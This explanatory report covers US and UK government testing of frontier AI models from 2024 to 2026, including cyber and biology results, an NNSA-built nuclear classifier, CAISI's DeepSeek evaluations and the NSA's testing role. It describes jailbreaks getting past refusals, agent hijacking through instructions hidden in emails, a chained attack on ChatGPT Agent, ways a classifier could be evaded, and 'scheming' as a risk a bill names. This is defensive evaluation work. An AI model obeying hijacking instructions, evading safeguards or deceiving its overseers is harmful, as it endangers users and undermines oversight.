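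US AISI and UK AISI (2024) turned Sonnet into an agent, a program that acts in steps. Their software sent the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, the software ran it on an isolated machine and returned the result, and the cycle continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. The testers first practised on separate tasks so that faults in their software wouldn't make the model look weak.

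The main measure for cyber tasks was the share that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This suits cyber tasks because an attacker who fails can try again. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used much the same method for o1. The table compares each model's scores with those of the best other model in the same test.

| Test | Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
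| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks for technical non-experts (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks for apprentices (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% (the report gives both) | 46% |
| Improving AI models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

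Many of these gaps are smaller than they look. The Sonnet test had only 14 apprentice-level tasks (those for someone with one to three years of professional experience), so Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% is a difference of one task. When UK AISI ran Sonnet again for the o1 report, on 13 such tasks, it scored 46%. Since the same model's score changed by ten points, it is hard to rank models that are a few points apart.

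The findings about the models' general level of skill are easier to trust. Both models solved most of the beginner tasks and fewer than half of the apprentice tasks. In the American test, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. British testers also gave Sonnet hints on a harder task with three security flaws. It repeatedly found two of them but couldn't exploit the central flaw, even with help.

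Experts from CISA and the NSA read the records of o1's attempts at the hacking challenges and commented on how realistic the tasks were. AISI ran the test and the security agencies added their knowledge, which is a small example of what the memorandum had asked for.

Only the American institute published results on biology. It used 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, with a baseline from PhD-level biologists. With access to ordinary bioinformatics software, Sonnet did slightly better than the biologists on DNA and protein sequences and about as well on reading tables. It did significantly worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. o1 came close to the biologists on sequences. It matched them on the 33 cloning questions when the testers took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts.

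Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, because it can eliminate wrong options without being able to work out the right answer. For the o1 report, the testers therefore rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer options. Scores generally fell, although many of o1's errors were small, such as answering 380 when the correct answer was 379.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, found the Sonnet results alarming. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* cited the model's performance with the software tools and its weak safeguards. The biology result gives little support for alarm, because Sonnet beat the experts in only one of five categories, the questions were about ordinary research rather than weapons, and nobody measured uplift. In the o1 report, the American institute said it was uncertain how the model's biological skills would translate into real risks.

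The Center had clearer results on safeguards. American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and in most cases they worked, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. NIST noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse. Still, if refusals are that easy to get round, testers have to assume that a determined user can use any of the model's capabilities.

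Neither test covered nuclear risks, and the o1 test also left out safeguards. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for release. It also had trouble using tools, so the institutes had to write workarounds, and its scores may be too low as a result. In both tests the institutes had limited time and spent far less than a human expert would have cost, so they couldn't establish the most that either model could do.

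Both reports also warn readers not to treat the measurements the two governments gave the companies as a judgment on whether a model is safe or suitable for release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results. The scores date from late 2024 and don't show what later models can do.

### How much depended on consent

Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to all this. If they had refused, AISI could not have tested either model before release. Biden had made both the unclassified and classified tests voluntary, and AISI's duty to test two models lapsed if no company cooperated. The criticism that everything depended on the companies' consent is therefore correct about access to unreleased commercial models.

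The rest of the memorandum's work did not all depend on companies' agreement. NNSA could build a secure facility, AISI could write benchmarks and the NSA could share results without it. NNSA also had to prepare to test open-weight models, which an agency can test without permission because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. By the time an agency tests one, however, the model is usually public and nobody can recall the copies. Government buyers also had some power, because a company that refused to let an agency test its product might lose the sale.

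Nuclear secrets may have been another exception. If NNSA found that a model's output contained Restricted Data, Energy could recommend action under the Atomic Energy Act, which applies whether or not a company has signed an agreement. It is unclear how the Act would treat a model that derived a secret from public physics. NNSA would also need to see the output first, which for an unreleased model again required the company's consent.

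Biden's executive order was the only rule that required companies to tell the government about unreleased models. After the election, the law firm Covington noted that Trump had promised to rescind the order but that it was unclear what would happen to the memorandum. In his first week in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked the order and left the memorandum in force. The agencies kept their assignments, but companies no longer had to report to them.

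## January 2025 to April 2026: a narrower mandate and the first joint results

Three days after revoking Biden's executive order, Trump replaced it with Executive Order 14179. The new order directed officials to review agencies' actions under the old one and to suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new policy, according to *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The order also called for a national AI plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

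Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 remained in force after the review, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted in a 2025 podcast. The 2025 changes mostly concerned Commerce. The White House later objected to the memorandum's "ideological mandates" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), but until June 2026 NNSA still led on nuclear risk and the NSA on classified cyber tests.

### From AISI to CAISI

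On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, and much of its work stayed the same. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it six tasks:

- help to write security guidelines and voluntary standards for AI
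- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- compare American and rival AI systems, and follow the use of foreign ones
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems
- develop and run tests with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office
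- represent the United States abroad, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments

Biden's memorandum had also listed "system autonomy" among the risks to test, along with privacy, discrimination and free expression where appropriate. Lutnick's statement named none of these. Its phrase "such as" still allowed tests of autonomy, but "demonstrable" made them harder to justify, because it is easier to show that a model finds software flaws than to show that it might one day evade control.

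Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is a strange complaint about AISI, which had no power to limit anyone. Neither of its published tests with Britain had measured discrimination or political speech. The complaint better fits the reporting duty Biden had imposed, which Trump had already ended.

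Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because the new centre was to hold AI to national security standards without letting standards limit innovators. A month later Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming marked a move away from long-term risks and public accountability and towards speed and global competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was more pleased. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties.

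A company offering an unreleased model for a chemical weapons test would have dealt with the same office, on the same voluntary terms, before and after June 2025. But the centre's task list now included promoting American AI abroad as well as measuring it, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt its comparisons of American and foreign models.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 is mostly about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology, but it has a short passage on testing frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The passage says that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It adds that, because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models are probably a preview of what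 its adversaries will have.

That gave an administration hostile to AI regulation a reason to keep testing. If a Chinese developer needs eight months to match an American model, a test of the American model gives the government up to eight months' warning.

The plan put CAISI in charge of these tests, in partnership with developers and agencies with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It didn't assign particular weapons to particular agencies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that the provision was consistent with both Lutnick's announcement and Biden's memorandum, so the earlier assignments could remain in place.

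Other agencies had supporting jobs:

| Who | Task in the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Energy, with the National Science Foundation | Pay for testbeds where researchers can try AI systems in secure, realistic settings |
| Homeland Security, with CAISI and the national cyber director | Set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats with infrastructure owners |
| Defense's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Develop ways to understand, control and harden AI models |
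| Intelligence agencies, Energy, CAISI and White House staff | Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects |
| CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions | Build national security tests and keep them up to date |

These were "recommended policy actions", and the passage on testing set no deadline or budget for them. The plan was less demanding in this respect than Biden's memorandum, which had at least set deadlines for NNSA and the NSA.

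The plan also gave Commerce two political jobs. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

### A nuclear filter built without the secrets

NNSA had begun testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum gave it the lead on nuclear risks. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the work public that November. It also reported that developers were competing for government contracts, and that Anthropic had just announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to sell to agencies. The company therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to cooperate.

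For a year NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment. Anthropic has published no findings from that stage, and outsiders can't tell how much nuclear help the models gave. But the work led to a classifier, a program that Anthropic could use itself to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

NNSA couldn't give Anthropic the correct answers to questions about weapon design because they were Restricted Data, so it wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level that let the company's staff read them. An indicator is a sign that a conversation may be turning dangerous. A safety team can learn which questions to flag without knowing the answers, just as a pharmacist can learn which combinations of purchases to report without learning how to turn them into an illegal drug.

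Anthropic's engineers turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they needed conversations with known labels, but using real ones was a problem because the company had promised its users privacy. They therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Some were meant to be worrying and others harmless. The engineers ran these through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, whose experts checked them against the expected labels. The engineers then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

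Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

The make-up of the test also follows from those three figures. Every error was a missed worrying prompt, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the share of worrying prompts multiplied by the 5.2% miss rate. That share was therefore about 73%, which in a set of 300 would mean roughly 220 worrying prompts and 80 harmless ones.

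Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have nearly a one in ten chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Harmless conversations also vastly outnumber dangerous ones in real use. Suppose users hold 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones. At the test's detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones, but a 1% false alarm rate would also flag 1,000 harmless ones. Only about one in twelve flagged conversations would be dangerous.

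The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. This was a sensible fix, though Anthropic had suggested that the absence of false alarms in its test meant the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions.

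Missed cases are harder to study than false alarms, because reviewers can notice when a conversation was wrongly flagged, but a dangerous conversation that the classifier passes looks like any other. Anthropic got some evidence when the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running, but they were employees imitating an attacker. The artificial prompts have a similar weakness, because they came from the same NNSA guidance as the classifier. A proliferator who spread a project over weeks of innocent-looking questions might not resemble the red-teamers or the artificial prompts.

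Even so, this classifier is the clearest public case of the division of labour producing something neither side could have built alone. Anthropic had the model and the user traffic, and NNSA knew which risks to look for. The company planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could make similar arrangements with NNSA. Other developers don't have to do so, and a classifier on a company's servers can't monitor an open-weight model that someone runs on their own hardware.

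### CAISI tests DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI released its first big publication under its new name, an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies.

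NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The performance gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The models differed much more on security.

One test measured agent hijacking, in which a poorly protected AI agent obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a message in its user's email. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

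CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions (190, according to the security news site iHLS). DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick said the evaluation showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This annoyed people who build on open models. Eric Hartford, who publishes "uncensored" models that seldom refuse a request, called the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He has a stake in the matter, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

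He is right that NIST presented no evidence of backdoors or spyware, and that sending prompts to DeepSeek's servers in China exposes a user's data while running the downloaded model on one's own computer doesn't. But he is wrong to suggest watching the network for suspicious traffic as a test of safety. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the models from local weights too. An agent that obeys a stranger's email is dangerous even if its model runs locally and never contacts China.

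Hartford also complained that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. CAISI did include OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not Meta's Llama or France's Mistral. A wider comparison would have helped, because the security gap may exist because DeepSeek spent less on safety training, in which case its budget matters more than its country of origin. CAISI also didn't check American models for American bias. Outsiders can't repeat its private tests, though keeping them private stops developers from training on them.

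Another weakness is that CAISI compared the best of four American models with the best of three from a single Chinese company. DeepSeek trailed the frontier, as CAISI found, but scores the center published that December show that it didn't trail every American model. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 scored 40.0% against 73.5% for GPT-5, but Opus 4 scored only 46.9%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V3.1 scored 77.6%, ahead of Opus 4's 66.7%. In software engineering, V3.1 was 12 points ahead of gpt-oss.

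The jailbreak result has a more basic limit, because a model's refusals can't protect the public from someone who downloads the model and removes them. NIST (2026) acknowledged this in July 2026 when it tested GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model that seemed harder to jailbreak and hijack than its rivals. The 94% figure therefore matters to a business that uses DeepSeek's model for customer service, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, since he could also remove the refusals from gpt-oss.

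### An eight-month gap, and how CAISI measured it

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. It solved 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, while DeepSeek V3.1 solved 36.7%. The two models solved the same share of tasks in Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

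DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

To get a single number from many tests, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use for comparing students who have sat different papers. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

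1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When capability equals difficulty, a model has a 50% chance of success. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI rescaled the capabilities so that an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

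The individual scores are less uniform:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Expert-level science (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
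| Abstract reasoning (partly private test) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics (three competitions) | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

Most of the lag comes from three rows. V4 Pro had almost caught up in mathematics but was far behind in hacking. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so the single abstract reasoning test counted as much as all three mathematics competitions together. Different weights would change the number of months it lagged.

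DeepSeek's figures were much better than CAISI's. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model or trained on material resembling the public tests, or CAISI may have run the model badly. To guard against running it badly, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results. It had also committed to its set of tests before seeing the scores. The gap is more likely due to DeepSeek's choice of tests or training material, but there are too few private tests to be sure.

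CAISI's findings on cost shifted in DeepSeek's favour between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. In 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which is some evidence against the charge that it only looks for bad news about China.

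The capability scores for Kimi and V4 Pro cover hacking and general science but do not cover help with chemical or biological weapons, which is the more awkward omission given the agencies' original question. Because both models are open-weight, public results on weapons would be especially useful to defenders, but they would also be useful to attackers, which may be why none are available.

### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent

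CAISI and UK AISI influenced a product more directly when they tested ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. The agent could browse websites and carry out tasks for users, sometimes while logged in to their accounts.

OpenAI said that September that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its agent. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. CAISI's team got past those protections by combining ordinary software weaknesses with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

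Meanwhile, UK AISI was attacking the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it details that ordinary users never see, and it sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Both governments' testers also worked on Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic let them see its classifiers' scores directly, so they could tell how close each attack had come to succeeding.

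Companies can act on this kind of test more easily than on a benchmark, because engineers can see from a working attack what to repair, whereas a score of 46% on hacking challenges needs interpretation. However, CAISI did its main red-teaming on the released product, so the public was already using it when CAISI found the flaws.

### Energy as tester and builder

While NNSA was helping Anthropic to block dangerous questions, the rest of the Energy Department was becoming a large builder and user of AI. The budget office's memorandum of April 2025 required big agencies to publish strategies for their use of AI, and the department published its own that September. On 24 November, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission and directing the department to build a shared AI platform for science.

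The platform was to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific data, train specialised models on that data, and let AI agents design experiments and run them in automated laboratories. Its research areas included biotechnology, nuclear energy and critical materials. The Department of Energy had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. By December the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

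Keeping testing and building together has advantages. Scientists at a laboratory that runs frontier models on its own machines learn how the models fail, and they can use the same secure computers for testing and building. They also find out sooner than most whether an AI agent speeds up laboratory work, the question Homeland Security's office left open in 2024.

But the department now depended on companies whose models it was supposed to examine. An alarming result from NNSA could embarrass a partner in the president's science programme, or delay a model that another laboratory was waiting for. No public evidence shows that this dependence has changed a result, though the secrecy around testing models for nuclear risks would make it hard for outsiders to tell.

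### Two answers from Congress

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the Department of Energy much more power. The department would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting rule, would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

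The programme would run classified tests and red-teaming for dangers including loss of control, use by hostile states or terrorists, threats to infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. Energy would have to propose a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days. The senators also asked for options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

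The bill would remove the need for companies' consent. It would ban release only if a developer failed to take part in the programme or to supply what Energy asked for. If the tests went badly, the bill itself would not stop the launch, and Congress would have to decide what to do with the findings. The bill would also have Energy examine its own partners, with no second agency to check its work. Congress had not passed it by the end of April 2026.

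The law Congress did pass, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, deals mainly with the AI that the military itself uses. Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. It gave the Defense Department until June 2026 to form a team under its chief AI office, and another year to produce a common framework for assessing the department's AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security. A separate steering committee was to study more advanced AI, including systems that might match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and how rivals might use it.

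The act also required the department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. Members of Congress had already cited CAISI's evaluation as proof that Chinese models were easy to subvert. The ban also covers other AI from China, regardless of how a particular model scores in evaluations.

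## May to August 2026: cyber testing moves to the National Security Agency

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic claimed that in a few weeks its staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These are flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about, so an attacker who learns of one first can use it before any patch exists.

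Anthropic offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers obtained a similar model. The company promised members $100 million in usage credits, and about 150 organisations received access, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

The count of flaws was Anthropic's own, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided some outside evidence. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that Mozilla found about 270 bugs using Mythos Preview and other models. Mozilla gave much of the credit to its harnesses, the software that steers a model, runs it at scale and filters out false alarms. With good harnesses, it had also found complicated bugs using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A model's danger therefore depends partly on what an attacker builds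 around it, which makes it harder to classify models as dangerous or harmless.

The Trump administration was interested in security testing before Mythos. Officials were already discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to one source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). After Mythos, officials also wanted to know what a commercial model could do for a hacker before it was released.

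### Five developers sign with CAISI

On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, so CAISI now had agreements with five big American developers.

CAISI had published detailed results for only a handful of models, although NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers had often reduced or removed a model's safeguards before CAISI evaluated it.

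The new agreements also allowed classified tests, and evaluators from other agencies regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA had belonged to the taskforce since 2024, so it could already examine unreleased models, but only through Commerce.

Commerce's hold on this work was weaker than it appeared from the announcement. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was new in the job. His predecessor, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly forced out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Within a week of announcing the agreements, Commerce removed the announcement from its website, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, according to Uren.

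The Post's sources described a "knife fight" between Commerce and the president's national security aides. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had proposed a new centre for evaluating models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking. But he also wanted Commerce to have a role, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

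Uren held much the same view. He thought the intelligence agencies should help test models wherever they had the expertise, but shouldn't do all the testing, because the NSA knows little about biological or chemical weapons and CAISI had a head start in building a testing team. The White House, however, seemed to favour the intelligence agencies, based on the plans Nextgov/FCW reported in *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

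### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, after rejecting an earlier draft with a longer review period. Section 3 creates a testing scheme for cyber capabilities only. The order doesn't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Trump's order gave the Treasury, the NSA (on behalf of the Secretary of War) and CISA (on behalf of the Secretary of Homeland Security) 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and Commerce (through the director of NIST). The order doesn't mention CAISI. Some early coverage overstated Commerce's role. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, for example, listed NIST among the agencies building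 the benchmark and left out the Treasury.

The scheme begins with the benchmark, a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also have to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Biden's reporting rule depended on the computing power used to train a model, which anyone could calculate in advance. Under Trump's order, a developer can't know whether its model qualifies until someone with access to the classified tests has run them.

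A developer may therefore ask the government, while a model is still under development, whether it would count as covered. The director of the NSA makes the final determination, but must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. The list does not include the Treasury or Commerce. The phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. DiMolfetta took it to mean that the director decides which models qualify.

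The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, chosen by the developer and the government together, that receive the model early to strengthen their defences. Any access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often said. If a company planned to give its model to banks and software makers on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. If the company skipped the partner stage, it's unclear what the 30 days would count back from. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access and doesn't specify how long the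 partners' access should last.

| Task | In charge | Consulted or assisting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National cyber director, science adviser, Commerce (NIST) |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA, other Defense officials |
| Choose trusted partners | Developer and federal government together | No agency named |
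| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA |

The last paragraph of section 3 rules out using the section to create any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. A company can decline to take part, or take part and still launch on schedule regardless of what the testers find. The order does not specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 30 days, or whether the 30 days include the time it spends deciding if a model is covered.

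David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, wrote that the framework was only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for every new version, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order contains no such limit, and a fixed threshold wouldn't create one, because if Mythos Preview were above it, any slightly better later model would be too. To test only the big jumps, the agencies would have to keep raising the threshold, and models with the abilities that caused the alarm in April would eventually fall below it.

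The three agencies that formally share the work are not equally able to do it. Trump had cut CISA's staff by a third and pushed out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed director since he took office, and his latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million. The Treasury leads on the financial sector's security but does not specialise in hacking. The NSA would probably have dominated the technical work even if the order had given all three agencies an equal vote on which models are covered.

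### The clearinghouse for software flaws

In section 2 of the order, Trump gave the Treasury until 2 July to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches.

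Models like Mythos create a need for this. If five companies each use a model to search the same widely used program for flaws, its maintainers may receive five reports of the same flaw, along with false alarms, and may have only a few volunteers to read them. A hospital that receives 40 patches in one week also needs to know which is most urgent. The order separately directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

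The clearinghouse would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws in important software. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its budget request for 2027.

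The NSA's membership in the clearinghouse creates another difficulty because the agency hacks as well as defends, and an unrepaired flaw is useful for both. A company might hesitate to report a flaw if it thought the NSA could use it before the patch was ready. The government has a procedure for deciding whether its agencies should report a flaw or keep it for spying, but Trump's order doesn't explain how it applies to flaws that companies bring to the clearinghouse.

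### An unpublished framework

The three agencies' deadline for the benchmark and framework was 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that they had met it but would not disclose the framework's contents, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was unclassified, unlike the benchmark and thresholds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An official said that talks on the next steps were under way, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

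The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to hide the test questions, since developers could train on them and foreign hackers could learn which attacks the NSA takes seriously. Those reasons don't justify hiding the procedures, such as how a company applies, who sees its model and how it can complain. Three large developers had seen a draft, so a smaller company deciding whether to join knew less about the terms than its biggest competitors.

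A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report, which relied on unnamed sources.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help researchers and companies, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish as much as possible. CAISI released its evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so the pause was either short or didn't cover Chinese models.

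In August the White House also told major developers that the voluntary tests would not include open-weight models. Cairncross said that month that the administration wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion makes these models easier to release, and the NSA can still download them afterwards. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so testing it early is more useful than testing a closed model of the same ability early. The exclusion matters more the closer the best open models come to closed ones such as Mythos.

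### What the NSA wanted access for

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said the agency was talking to many of the developers, but he didn't name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. DiMolfetta noted that Kosiba's remarks didn't establish that the testing programme was running.

"Access" could also mean several things. The NSA might use a model through a company's own service, run a copy on a government network or receive it for security testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for example, became available to federal customers in August, a month after their public release. Such access lets an agency use a model but gives the government no warning before the public release.

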